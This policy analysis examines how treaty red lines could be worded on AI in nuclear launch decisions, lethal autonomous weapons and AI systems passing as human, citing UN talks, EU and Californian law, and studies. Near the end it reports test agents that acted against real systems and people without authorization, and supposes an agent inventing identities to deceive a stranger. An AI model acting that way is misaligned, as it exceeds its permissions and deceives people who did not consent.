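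This red line is a use prohibition that binds states. It has no numerical threshold, and nobody can authorize an exception. Some of its wording looks fussy because it has to cover hard cases.

The first case is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built in the 1980s to retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, the leadership could switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and it had lost contact with the high command, the power to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly over the country, broadcasting launch orders to the missiles below. Accounts differ on how much choice the officers had, and the designers reportedly considered a version without any officers.

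A version of Perimeter with officers who can refuse to launch complies with the clause if the law gives them the authority, but a version without officers violates it. The clause requires a person to act after the events that prompted the attack because a government might otherwise argue that its leaders made the decision when they switched the system on. The words "whether or not it uses AI" also matter, because it would be strange to forbid a neural network to start a nuclear war but allow a simple circuit to do it. Perimeter apparently worked by checking a short list of conditions, which few people would now call AI, so the FAQ's ban on delegation "to AI systems" might not cover it.

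The words "or confirm" are included because British prime ministers write sealed letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A clause that required a fresh order after the attack would ban any letter ordering retaliation, and Britain would probably refuse to sign it. A commander who opens the letter and decides whether to carry it out can count as the person confirming the attack.

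The second case is harder. A president has one minute to respond, sees nothing except an AI system's assessment that missiles are on their way, and approves a counterattack. On a literal reading, the state has complied, because an authorized person confirmed the attack and could have refused. But someone else could fairly reply that the president was not really able to refuse, having no information with which to question the assessment. This is a borderline case. (Operators who routinely approve conventional strikes raise the same problem.)

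Drafters could require a minimum time for the decision, but an intercontinental missile takes only about half an hour to arrive, and one launched from a nearby submarine can take much less. States that plan to launch before incoming missiles land would reject the requirement. It would also forbid a quick decision by a president who had used no AI. The drafters could instead agree that a standing instruction to approve whatever the system recommends counts as delegation. That would settle the most extreme version of the case, but a president who simply trusts what the screen shows would remain a borderline case.

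In the third case, an AI system detects and assesses an attack, and a president who also has other sources of information decides how to respond. The clause clearly allows this. Under the FAQ's wording, it is unclear whether this is allowed, because assessing an attack might count as a critical command-and-control decision. The 2022 joint pledge would require some human involvement in the assessment too.

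The last case is an autonomous vehicle carrying a nuclear weapon, such as Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia has been developing. If an authorized person orders an attack on a particular port and the torpedo steers itself there, the state complies with the clause, just as it would with a ballistic missile that nobody steers after launch. If the state sends the torpedo on patrol with instructions to attack once it stops receiving signals from home, the state violates the clause, because nobody confirms the attack after the signals stop.

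The clause is harder to apply to targets. If a torpedo's software switches to another port because the assigned one is blocked, no person has approved the new target, so allowing the switch is a violation. But a government could approve a list of twenty ports and let the software choose among them. The clause doesn't specify whether approving a list is enough, so the drafters would have to add a sentence that does.

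Even where the wording is clear, outsiders would find it difficult to check whether a state complies, because launch procedures, software and standing orders are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. Resolution 80/23 only asks nuclear-armed states to share information about their safeguards voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". Kimball proposes regular reports to a standing group of government experts, which would give other countries more information but would still depend on each state reporting honestly. This evidence gap is large, but closing it would not require measuring the abilities of AI, because an inspector with full access to the launch system could establish whether a human had to approve a launch.

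### AI influence on the decision

The main objection to a narrow clause is that it would prohibit something governments say they don't intend to do, while allowing uses of AI they have already adopted. In March 2026, the commander of US nuclear forces told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission, where they help to analyse and interpret "vast data streams". An AI system with no authority over a decision about nuclear weapons can still affect it by shaping the information the leader relies on.

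Suppose that an AI system combines radar and satellite data and wrongly reports, with 97% confidence, that forty missiles are coming. The president asks for options, and other software produces three, all nuclear. The president has a few minutes left to decide and chooses one. This meets the clause's requirement that a human make the decision, but the AI system's mistake has still led to a nuclear war.

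Kimball describes several ways this could happen. Leaders under stress may trust a computer's advice over their own judgment (automation bias). Software that merges many sources into one coherent picture can give them false confidence in that picture, and an adversary might have tampered with the data. Faster analysis may lead commanders to expect faster decisions, leaving less time to notice an error. Kimball considers a human in the loop necessary but "clearly insufficient", and adds that the major nuclear powers have not held sustained talks about what each means by the term.

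He is probably right that influence is the more likely danger, at least for now. But a narrow ban would still be worth having, because a person who might be misled is safer than a system with no person in it. Petrov didn't believe his computers' warning that an attack was under way. If the Soviet system had launched automatically on the same data, his doubts would have made no difference. A government's reluctance to automate the decision may also weaken if it starts to fear an attack too fast for its leaders to answer, which is roughly the fear that produced Perimeter. Governments can agree to the ban easily today because none of them would have to give up any system it admits to having.

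Governments would give up little by signing the clause against AI control of nuclear launch, which is also a reason for some suspicion. A government that had signed could cite the clause in response to questions about AI in its early-warning system. The treaty could reduce this risk by stating that compliance with the clause doesn't show that other uses of AI in nuclear command are safe.

A direct ban on dangerous influence is much harder to word precisely. In July 2026, Nobel laureates and other experts meeting in Italy called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). Hardly any government would object to that, since each would consider its own integration careful. A treaty would have to specify which practices count as reckless.

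Kimball's own suggestions are more specific. One is that AI software that assists early-warning and launch systems should remain physically disconnected from launch authority. An engineer with access could check this separation, and requiring it would be a good way to implement the narrow clause. But it would do little to limit AI's influence on the launch decision, because a person would still pass the system's conclusions to the president.

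His other suggestion is to keep AI-assisted software out of choosing targets, both in war plans and during a nuclear war. This would restrict AI's influence by removing it from one kind of advice. The term "AI-assisted" would create borderline cases, because military planners have used computers to match weapons to targets for decades, and no obvious point separates an old optimization program from an AI system. Drafters could list the permitted functions, such as calculating a missile's range, or ban any software that ranks targets. Either would be clearer than the word "critical", but nuclear-armed states would have to give up more and so would have more reason to refuse.

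For that reason, a rule on targeting software belongs in a separate article from the rule that a human must make the launch decision. If negotiators put both under a ban on delegating "critical command-and-control decisions", a dispute about planning software would become a dispute about the whole ban. With separate articles, states that could not agree on the software could still sign the rule on launch decisions.

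## Lethal autonomous weapons

Governments have spent much longer drafting rules on autonomous weapons than on AI in nuclear launch. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons for about ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention is a 1980 treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026, the group agreed on a description of a lethal autonomous weapon, but it made less progress on what armies should be forbidden to do with one.

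The FAQ's red line would prohibit anyone from using a weapon system to kill a person "without meaningful human control", so negotiators have to decide which weapons raise the issue of control, and then how much control is enough.

### The experts' definition

Delegates to the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) worked from a draft that their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The 18 December 2025 version of the draft, titled *Rolling text*, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

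"Functionally integrated" means that the parts work together, even if they are far apart. A camera on a hill, a computer in a lorry and a gun in a field would form one system if the computer could find a target through the camera and fire the gun. A laptop that prints a list of targets for an artillery officer would not form a system with the artillery.

Identifying a target means recognizing from sensor data that something is, say, a tank rather than a tractor. Selecting it means choosing to attack that tank, and engaging it means using force. A weapon has to be able to do all three to meet the definition, so each extra verb is one more way for a weapon to fall outside it. An earlier draft had only "select and engage", and delegates argued over "identify" for much of their September 2025 session, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a bulletin from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament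 group that follows the talks.

The operator must be absent from "the execution of these tasks", so launching the weapon or switching it on doesn't count as intervening. Under the first of three sub-paragraphs, a weapon still counts if a person set the parameters of the target. For example, a commander may limit a drone to tanks inside a ten-kilometre square, but the drone still selects which tank to attack. Under the second, a weapon still counts when an army uses it in a way that kills nobody, such as destroying an empty lorry. The third leaves states free to change the definition later or exempt certain types of weapon.

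The second sub-paragraph makes "lethal" more of a label than a condition a weapon must meet. Some delegations disliked this. In a debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), South Korea suggested adding a phrase about lethal force to the main sentence. Panama's delegate had argued earlier in the debate that "lethal" has no basis in international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which also protects civilians from injury and their property from damage.

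The delegates adopted their final report overnight on 4–5 September 2026. A few hours earlier, in den Bosch had displayed the paragraph containing the definition and read into the record how the group understood it, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript. The table compares his account with the December draft.

| Point | Draft of December 2025 | The chair's account, 4 September 2026 |
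|---|---|---|
| Ability | The system "can" identify, select and engage | The system "is capable of" doing so |
| Purpose of the design | Not mentioned | Irrelevant; the group considered proposals based on purpose or primary function and did not adopt them |
| People set a category of targets | The weapon still counts | The weapon still counts |
| People choose the specific target or group of targets | Not mentioned | The weapon does not count |
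| The weapon kills nobody | It still counts | It still counts |

The second row defines a weapon by its abilities, whereas the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons bans lasers according to what they were designed to do. Ability is easier for an outsider to establish, because an engineer who has the weapon can test it without the designers' papers.

But a modern weapon's abilities depend largely on its software. A drone might carry target-recognition software that the manufacturer has locked, or it might need an update that takes ten minutes to install. The chair didn't explain whether either drone would already be "capable". A treaty would have to, since otherwise a state could keep thousands of drones that fall outside the definition but would meet it after one update.

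### Targets that a person has chosen

The new exclusion in the fourth row caused the most disagreement. It is meant for fire-and-forget weapons, such as a missile that steers itself to a ship the launching crew has already chosen. Ireland's delegate, sharing a concern raised by Brazil and Pakistan, called it a loophole. The longer and further a weapon flies, the less reliable the operator's original assessment of the target becomes. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack. In another United Nations transcript, a delegation objected to adding "the moment of engagement". In its view, it mattered who had determined the target, not when the weapon carried out that decision.

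Delegates also disagreed about where to put the word "specific". If ten lorries are crossing a bridge, a person who chooses "a specific group of targets" picks the convoy, and the weapon may decide which lorry to hit, whereas a person who chooses "a group of specific targets" picks each lorry. Bangladesh, Panama and Colombia preferred the second wording. The chair kept the first, but recorded that the group must be one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, so a category like "tanks" is not enough.

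That reading is sensible, but it rests on the chair's statement. A government that later took "specific group" to mean "the enemy's tanks in this valley" would contradict the chair, though perhaps not the text. In the blinding-laser talks, by contrast, the delegates wrote their reading of the disputed word into the article.

### Five hard cases

Many warships carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles. The American Phalanx, for example, can detect a missile by radar, track it and fire without further orders. It clearly meets the experts' definition, even though it aims at objects rather than people and its crew can switch it off. It would still meet the definition if the crew kept it in manual mode, because the definition depends on what a weapon can do. Navies have used the Phalanx for decades with little controversy, which is a good reason not to ban everything the definition covers.

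Loitering munitions fly over an area until they find a target, then crash into it. The Israeli Harpy searches for radar transmissions and dives at their source. It counts as an autonomous weapon because its crew chooses only the type of target and the weapon finds the specific one. Other loitering munitions send video to an operator who picks the target. These don't count unless their software can also pick one. The two kinds can look identical from outside, so an external inspection may not show which kind a weapon is.

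Mines are harder to classify. A simple landmine, which explodes without human intervention when enough weight presses on it, is a borderline case. It could be said to select victims by weight, but the word "identify" suggests that it doesn't count, because a pressure plate reacts in the same way to a soldier and a cow. The American CAPTOR, a Cold War naval mine, would count because it listened for submarines and released a torpedo at them.

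In the fourth case, an operator marks a lorry on a screen, jamming cuts the operator's link to the drone, and the drone completes the attack by itself. A person chose the lorry, so the exclusion applies. If the drone is instead programmed to look for any military vehicle after losing the link, it counts as a lethal autonomous weapon.

Suppose one drone has both modes, and its crew uses it only against a lorry they have marked. The chair said that a system with the capability is covered when anyone uses it, which would include this drone. But the exclusion depends on who chose the target, and the crew did, so the drone would also be excluded. Drafters could avoid this conflict by basing the requirements for testing and review on what the weapon can do, and the rules for soldiers in an attack on who chose the target.

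The definition doesn't cover software that only recommends targets if an officer reads the recommendation and separately orders a strike. If the recommendation goes straight to a gun that fires automatically, the definition clearly covers the software and the gun together.

### The American and Chinese definitions

The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition does not include the word "identify". The directive separately covers semi-autonomous weapons, which are intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The experts' new exclusion looks much like this category, except that the American version depends on what the weapon is intended to do.

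The directive excludes mines. It treats a ship's missile defences as autonomous, but exempts them from an extra review by senior officials if operators supervise them. Meeting the American definition subjects a weapon to testing and, often, that review, but doesn't make it illegal.

China took a different approach in a 2022 working paper for the expert group, which described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by five features:

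- The weapon carries a sufficiently lethal charge.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics, as the paper seems to require, the category is almost empty, and none of the weapons above qualifies. The landmine comes close, lacking only the ability to learn. A state could build a lethal, indiscriminate weapon that learns and keep it out of the category by adding an off switch. Most governments could easily accept a ban on weapons with all five characteristics, because few commanders would want them.

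### How much control is enough

The experts' definition doesn't forbid anything by itself. The December draft separately prohibits using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. These prohibitions largely apply existing law to a new kind of weapon, so a state that believes its weapon is lawful today would have little reason to change its mind.

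The requirement of human control could add more. Under the December draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. States should ensure this control by limiting the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. They should also ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can disable itself.

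By September, the chair had changed the phrase to "control and human judgment". In the new order, "human" no longer clearly describes the control. Israel's delegate welcomed the change, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), because the old phrase could suggest that a person must supervise the weapon continuously. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army needs. For example, a software limit that keeps a drone within a certain area is a control, though no human operates it during the attack.

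Singapore objected to a proposal that people should keep the capacity to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. Its delegate argued that a person could not intervene meaningfully when missiles were a few seconds away. The Red Cross agreed that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but said it does require people to control the weapon's effects in a particular attack. Bangladesh wanted to rule out human involvement that was "merely remote or procedural".

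Suppose an army launches a drone to destroy any tank it finds in an area of 20 square kilometres over two hours. A campaigner could object that nobody chose the particular tank, and the commander could reply that people chose the area, the period and the type of target. The Global Call's standard of "meaningful human control" is vague enough to support either position.

The experts' version gives an outsider more to check. An inspector with access to the drone could establish whether the limits exist and whether anyone can deactivate it. But the draft doesn't specify whether 20 square kilometres is too large an area or two hours too long. The Red Cross noted the lack of such thresholds and argued that all the measures should be compulsory. Canada did not consider them cumulative obligations, and Russia later said states should choose their own forms and methods of control, according to the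 United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The Red Cross proposes banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, Anews reports. Every weapon is somewhat unpredictable, so drafters of the first ban would again have to choose how much unpredictability to allow. The second ban is the easiest of these standards to apply. An engineer could put the drone in front of dummies and vehicles and see which it attacks, or examine the target types in its software. The tank-hunting drone would pass unless it were programmed to target soldiers.

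Borderline cases would remain, such as a drone that attacks motorcycles, since hitting the motorcycle nearly always means hitting the rider. The rule would also, oddly, permit an autonomous attack that kills four people inside a tank but forbid one on a single soldier outside it. Supporters reasonably reply that a tank is a military object whatever its crew is doing, whereas a soldier on foot may be wounded or surrendering, and the software would have to detect that. A state that wanted automatic guns on its border would probably still reject the rule.

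In September, the Red Cross made a similar distinction between objects. It asked the chair to restore a limit that would allow only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. A house can also become a lawful target if soldiers fire from it, but the soldiers may have left by the time the weapon arrives.

### What the experts removed

Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the final September text. It lists the deletion of references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The organization also objects that the text now refers only to humanitarian law instead of all international law. A week later, In den Bosch's summary used a slightly broader phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict".

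The loss of reliability and predictability matters most for definition. Engineers can measure how often a weapon mistakes a bus for a tank, so a later treaty could have defined "reliable" with a number. Without a number, "reliable" would have left much the same disagreement as "meaningful".

The chair had already dropped a paragraph on manufacturing and other acts from the draft of 3 September. In another UN transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. In the same draft, he replaced words such as "substantially" with "material" because he found them unhelpfully ambiguous, though it is unclear what this change resolves.

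The United States sought flexibility on human judgment, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, and both it and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. The American directive is similarly flexible. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate can differ between a ship's gun with seconds to react and a strike planned over several days. This is a fair reason to avoid a single rule for every weapon, but a weaker reason to avoid separate rules for different weapons.

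### "Fully autonomous weapons" in a contract

In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic tried to keep a similar line with the US Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, one of them for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described these in a public statement that February as weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets. He argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The two sides failed to agree, and the department moved to exclude the company as a supply-chain risk.

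Amodei's description clearly covers a drone on which Claude chooses and attacks targets with nobody involved. The experts' definition also covers a ship's gun whose crew watches and can press a stop button, but Amodei's description fits that gun less well because the crew isn't "entirely" out of the loop.

Defining autonomous weapons does not settle which uses of a general-purpose model a contract forbids. An engineer might ask Claude to write the target-recognition program for a drone, which later runs the program without Claude. Even if the drone is a fully autonomous weapon, Claude is not part of it. A supplier that wants to forbid this has to ban using the model to help develop such weapons as well as to operate them.

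OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department and published some of the language. Under the published terms, its system would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This clause relies on the government's rules instead of a new definition. But the department's directive calls for appropriate human judgment and doesn't require a person to approve every attack, so the clause may forbid little. The department could also change its policy.

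The dispute was therefore partly about who decides how the models may be used. A clearer definition would have helped both sides see which uses they disagreed about, but the department objected to a supplier restricting any lawful use. Anthropic's exception was also not a red line in the strict sense, because Amodei argued that the models were not yet reliable enough for such weapons, which left room for allowing them once the models improved.

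### Operators who approve without reviewing

The Athens Roundtable's requirement of "explicit human confirmation" before lethal force looks much clearer than "meaningful human control", because an inspector could test whether the weapon can fire before someone presses a button. However, that person might press the button without checking anything first.

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 published interviews with intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was male. The Israeli military disputed the account and said that analysts examined targets independently.

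The experts' definition works badly when an operator approves a target without looking. If approval counts as an operator's intervention, the system isn't an autonomous weapon, and the rules on control don't apply to it. A lawyer could argue that pressing a button without looking is not intervening in the selection of a target, but another could point out that the operator could have refused. The December draft asks states to reduce automation bias only for weapons that meet the definition.

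Drafters could require that the operator see evidence besides the program's conclusion, have time to examine it, and be able to refuse without punishment. A minimum time alone would be easy to evade, since an operator can wait two minutes without reading anything. Armies could also test whether operators review targets by slipping false ones into exercises and counting how many they reject.

Such tests would give an inspector usable evidence, but only if the army cooperated. After a real strike, outsiders may know very little. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information doesn't always establish how far humans were involved in individual attacks.

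### The November conference

The treaty's member states met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots had argued that the text was a good enough basis for negotiating a binding protocol within a year. Instead, the states gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". A majority wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them.

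An agreed definition was therefore not enough to start treaty negotiations. The definition may also be less settled than the consensus suggests, because accepting it committed states to very little. Before the adoption without a vote in September, Türkiye stated for the record that the definition was only descriptive and that the references to control and human judgment created no new legal standard. Governments may argue over the words "capable" and "specific" again once a prohibition depends on them.

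## AI systems that pass as human

Lawmakers have got further with AI posing as human than with autonomous weapons, and several disclosure laws are already in force. The laws differ partly because "impersonation" can mean three things:

- Failing to disclose. A customer chats with "Anna" on a shop's website, and nothing on the page shows that Anna is an AI system.
- Claiming to be human. The customer asks whether Anna is a real person, and the chatbot answers yes.
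- Imitating a particular person. A father gets a phone call from an AI clone of his daughter's voice, asking for money.

Imitating a real person and hiding that a system is AI can occur separately. For example, a museum chatbot can talk like Einstein under a sign explaining that it is AI.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines would prohibit systems that make users think they are dealing with a person and don't disclose that they are AI. That covers Anna's silence if the customer takes her for a person, and it covers the call to the father only because he thinks a human is speaking. The line doesn't restrict imitation itself, so it allows the museum's Einstein. The line is less clear about false claims to be human. Suppose the shop's page has a notice that Anna is AI, but the customer misses it and Anna then claims to be a person. The chatbot has deceived the customer, but a literal reader could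 conclude that the shop complied because the notice disclosed that Anna is AI.

The two bans in the OECD site's article, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, cover different kinds of impersonation. The use prohibition covers imitating someone's voice, appearance or writing, and read literally, it would close the museum's exhibit. The behaviour prohibition requires that a system "by design" never make false claims. It also rules out misleading images and any suggestion that the system is physically present. Neither ban expressly requires a notice at the start of a conversation. Anna's human name and photograph might breach the behaviour prohibition, but her silence alone might not.

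### What existing laws require

Five existing rules give negotiators wording to compare. The Chinese entry follows the draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025.

| Rule | Whom it binds | When disclosure is due | Is intent to deceive required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Providers of AI systems that interact with people | By the first interaction, unless the AI nature is obvious | No |
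| EU AI Act, Article 50(4), on deepfakes | Organizations and professionals that use AI to make them | By the time a person first sees or hears the content | No |
| California's bot law | Anyone who uses a bot to communicate online with a person in California | No fixed time, but disclosure is a defence | Yes |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | If a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human | No |
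| China's rules on human-like interaction services | Providers of services that simulate a personality and engage users emotionally | Prominently, with reminders at certain points | No |

The EU rule on interaction is the broadest. It requires providers to design their systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI (European Commission, *Article 50*). A provider is anyone who develops a system, or has it developed, and launches it under their own name, so a shop that commissions Anna may be one. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) notes that amendments to the Act that July postponed some other duties but not this one. Only the separate duty to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form has a grace period, which runs until 2 December for systems already on the market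 (European Commission, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*). Breaches of Article 50 can carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The exception for obvious cases depends on what a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would notice. This standard leaves plenty of room for argument, and the European Commission (2026) tried to clarify it in guidelines published on 20 July. Under the guidelines, a provider should first work out who is likely to encounter the system, including children and elderly people, and then consider what an average member of that audience would notice. The exception applies only where there is "almost no doubt left". It covers a coding assistant available only to professional programmers and a computer-controlled character in a single-player video game. It doesn't cover a helpdesk chatbot or a robotic pet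 that closely resembles a real animal. The Commission doesn't accept that people will recognize a chatbot just because most people know chatbots exist.

The guidelines also list notices that are insufficient by themselves: a sentence in the provider's terms and conditions, a watermark that only software can read, and the word "assistant".

The Commission's guidelines do not bind courts or companies. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) said they would apply only after formal adoption in all the EU's languages. By 5 November, the page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted and offered 23 language versions. A voluntary code of practice covers marking and labelling content, but not the duty to tell people they are talking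 to a chatbot. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) says that even for labelling, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-generated or altered image, recording or video that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make one must label it, though evident satire and fiction can carry a less obtrusive label. The labelling clause does not ban imitation, so a labelled deepfake of a prime minister remains legal under it.

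The Commission reads even "existing", which looks like the clearest word in that definition, to include people and things that "can plausibly exist". A realistic video of an invented doctor would therefore count. This makes sense as policy, because an invented doctor can mislead patients as well as a real one can. But it also turns a rule about imitating real people into a rule about realistic content. If states want that broader rule, a treaty should state it in its text.

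The clause leaves out some obvious cases of imitation. Its definition of a deepfake doesn't include text, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that writes messages in a minister's name and style. The Act also exempts people who make deepfakes for purely personal reasons, even if they post them on social media.

### Intent and companionship

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. A person violates *Business and Professions Code section 17941* only if they intend to mislead someone about a bot's artificial identity, in order to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication and to promote a sale or influence a vote.

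A prosecutor would have to prove all of this. If a bot poses as a neighbour and accurately describes a mattress for sale, its owner might not be liable, because the owner lied only about the bot. If a scammer's bot poses as a lover and asks for a gift of money, only ordinary fraud law would apply, because the scammer isn't selling anything or seeking a vote. The California Legislature's *CA AB410* (2025), a bill to amend the bot law, stalled in committee in August 2025.

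The state's newer law, the California Legislature's *CA SB243*, does not require intent. An operator must give clear notice if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, and must repeat the notice at least every three hours for users known to be minors. But the law applies only to companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes chatbots used solely for customer service, according to Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), so Anna is exempt however human she seems.

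China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Under the December 2025 draft, providers would have to remind users prominently that they were talking to AI, including when someone first used the service, logged in again or showed signs of dependence. They would also have to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. As in SB 243, the main concern was emotional attachment to a machine, which can develop even in people who know they are talking to one.

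When a law requires intent, violations are hard to prove because a conversation rarely shows what the bot's owner was thinking. The weakness of laws that don't require intent is that someone has to judge whether an ordinary person would be fooled, unless the law always requires a notice.

### Whether people can tell

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, measured how often AI systems pass as human in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each participant exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decided which of the two was human. The 284 participants were students or people recruited online. A participant who guessed at random would pick the AI system as the human half the time.

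The researchers told some of the models to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had these instructions, participants took it for the human in 73% of its games, more often than they picked the real person. The rate for Meta's Llama 3.1 with the same instructions was 56%, which was not reliably different from chance. Without the persona, the rates fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for Llama. The rate for ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, was 23%.

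People also have trouble recognizing AI-generated voices. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid played listeners recordings of real people and AI copies of their voices. Listeners thought a copy and the original were the same person about 80% of the time, and they identified an AI-generated voice as artificial only about 60% of the time.

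The results support the Commission's narrow reading of "obvious", although the systems tested are old and five minutes of small talk is an unusual situation. They also suggest that prohibiting the capability would work badly, because GPT-4.5 passed or failed depending on a paragraph of instructions. A ban on models "able to pass as human" would cover almost every modern chatbot, including those that introduce themselves as AI.

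Models are inconsistent about revealing that they are AI. Alex Diep's *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs* (2025) describes 19,200 trials with 16 models with public weights. Diep assigned the models professional roles, such as neurosurgeon or financial adviser, and asked where their expertise came from. The share of answers revealing that the speaker was AI ranged from about 3% to about 74% across models, and model size explained little of the difference. Explicitly permitting models to reveal this raised the overall rate from about a quarter to about two-thirds.

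Inventing a medical degree is close to claiming to be human, but a model playing a neurosurgeon might still have said it was an AI if asked directly. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often models outright deny being an AI. It shows that a developer can't assume a model will volunteer that it is an AI while playing a role, and that an extra line of instructions can greatly change its answers.

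### Five hard cases

The first is a role-play in which a user asks a chatbot to be a detective in 1920s Chicago, and the chatbot, in character, insists that it is human. The Global Call's wording allows this, since the user isn't deceived. The OECD site's behaviour prohibition would forbid it, because the system must not claim to be a real person even when instructed to. The Commission's guidelines fall in between, requiring disclosure whenever someone asks about the system's nature or seems likely to be confused about it. A question asked as part of the story presumably doesn't count, but after three weeks of nightly conversations it may be hard to tell whether the user is still role-playing.

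A disclosure rule is harder to apply to a phone agent than to a website, because a caller can't look back at a banner. Suppose an agent announces at the start that it is AI and then talks for 20 minutes. Under the guidelines, one prominent notice is usually enough, but a distinctive tone without words isn't. For medical or financial advice, reminders are likely to be necessary. If the caller hands the phone to her husband, the agent should identify itself again, because the notice is due before each person's first interaction. If he asks whether he is talking to a human, the guidelines require a true answer, while under the Global Call's wording the opening announcement might be sufficient.

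In the third case, a manager asks an AI system to draft an email, reads it and sends it under her own name. None of the rules requires disclosure, because the recipient is corresponding with the manager and the guidelines exclude AI output that a person has "properly reviewed" and sent. The case becomes borderline if she approves 500 replies an hour without reading them. As with officers who approve air strikes at a glance, the rule's meaning then depends on how careful the review has to be. The Commission specifies that the possibility of human intervention does not by itself remove the duty to disclose.

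The fourth case is an agent that haggles over a second-hand sofa through its owner's account. The seller sees the owner's name and photograph and reasonably assumes that the owner is typing. In the guidelines, the Commission expects providers to design agents that disclose that they are AI and whom they act for. If a provider can't predict whether an agent will interact with people, the agent should identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. This goes further than the AI Act, which does not use the word "agent", as Conventus Law noted when discussing an earlier draft of the guidelines.

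California's bot law may not cover a buyer's AI agent that messages a seller about a sofa. The law defines a bot as an account where "all or substantially all" of the activity is not the result of a person, according to Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019). If the buyer writes half of the messages, the account probably isn't a bot. The Global Call's wording has a different gap, because it refers to "users" and the seller is not obviously a user of the buyer's agent. Replacing "users" with "people" would close that gap.

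In the last case, no person intends the deception. For example, an agent in a safety test might invent several identities to persuade a stranger to help it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published an account of tests in which agents had acted against real systems and people without authorization. Schwab and colleagues mention nineteen such events across ten of the institute's evaluation runs. A law like California's, which depends on a person's intent to mislead, would not cover the invented identities. A rule like Article 50(1) fits better because it requires providers to design systems that disclose that they are AI, regardless of intent.

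The AI Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. If an agent messages a stranger during a test that was meant to stay in an artificial environment, the evaluators could argue that the exemption covers them, and the stranger could argue that the conditions were real. A treaty could settle this by limiting the exemption to interactions with people who have agreed to take part in the test.

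### A clause that needs no capability threshold

Drafters could deal with most of these cases in a clause such as:

> An AI system that converses with people shall tell each person at the start that it is an AI, and shall not deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks. No one shall design, instruct or alter a system to do otherwise.

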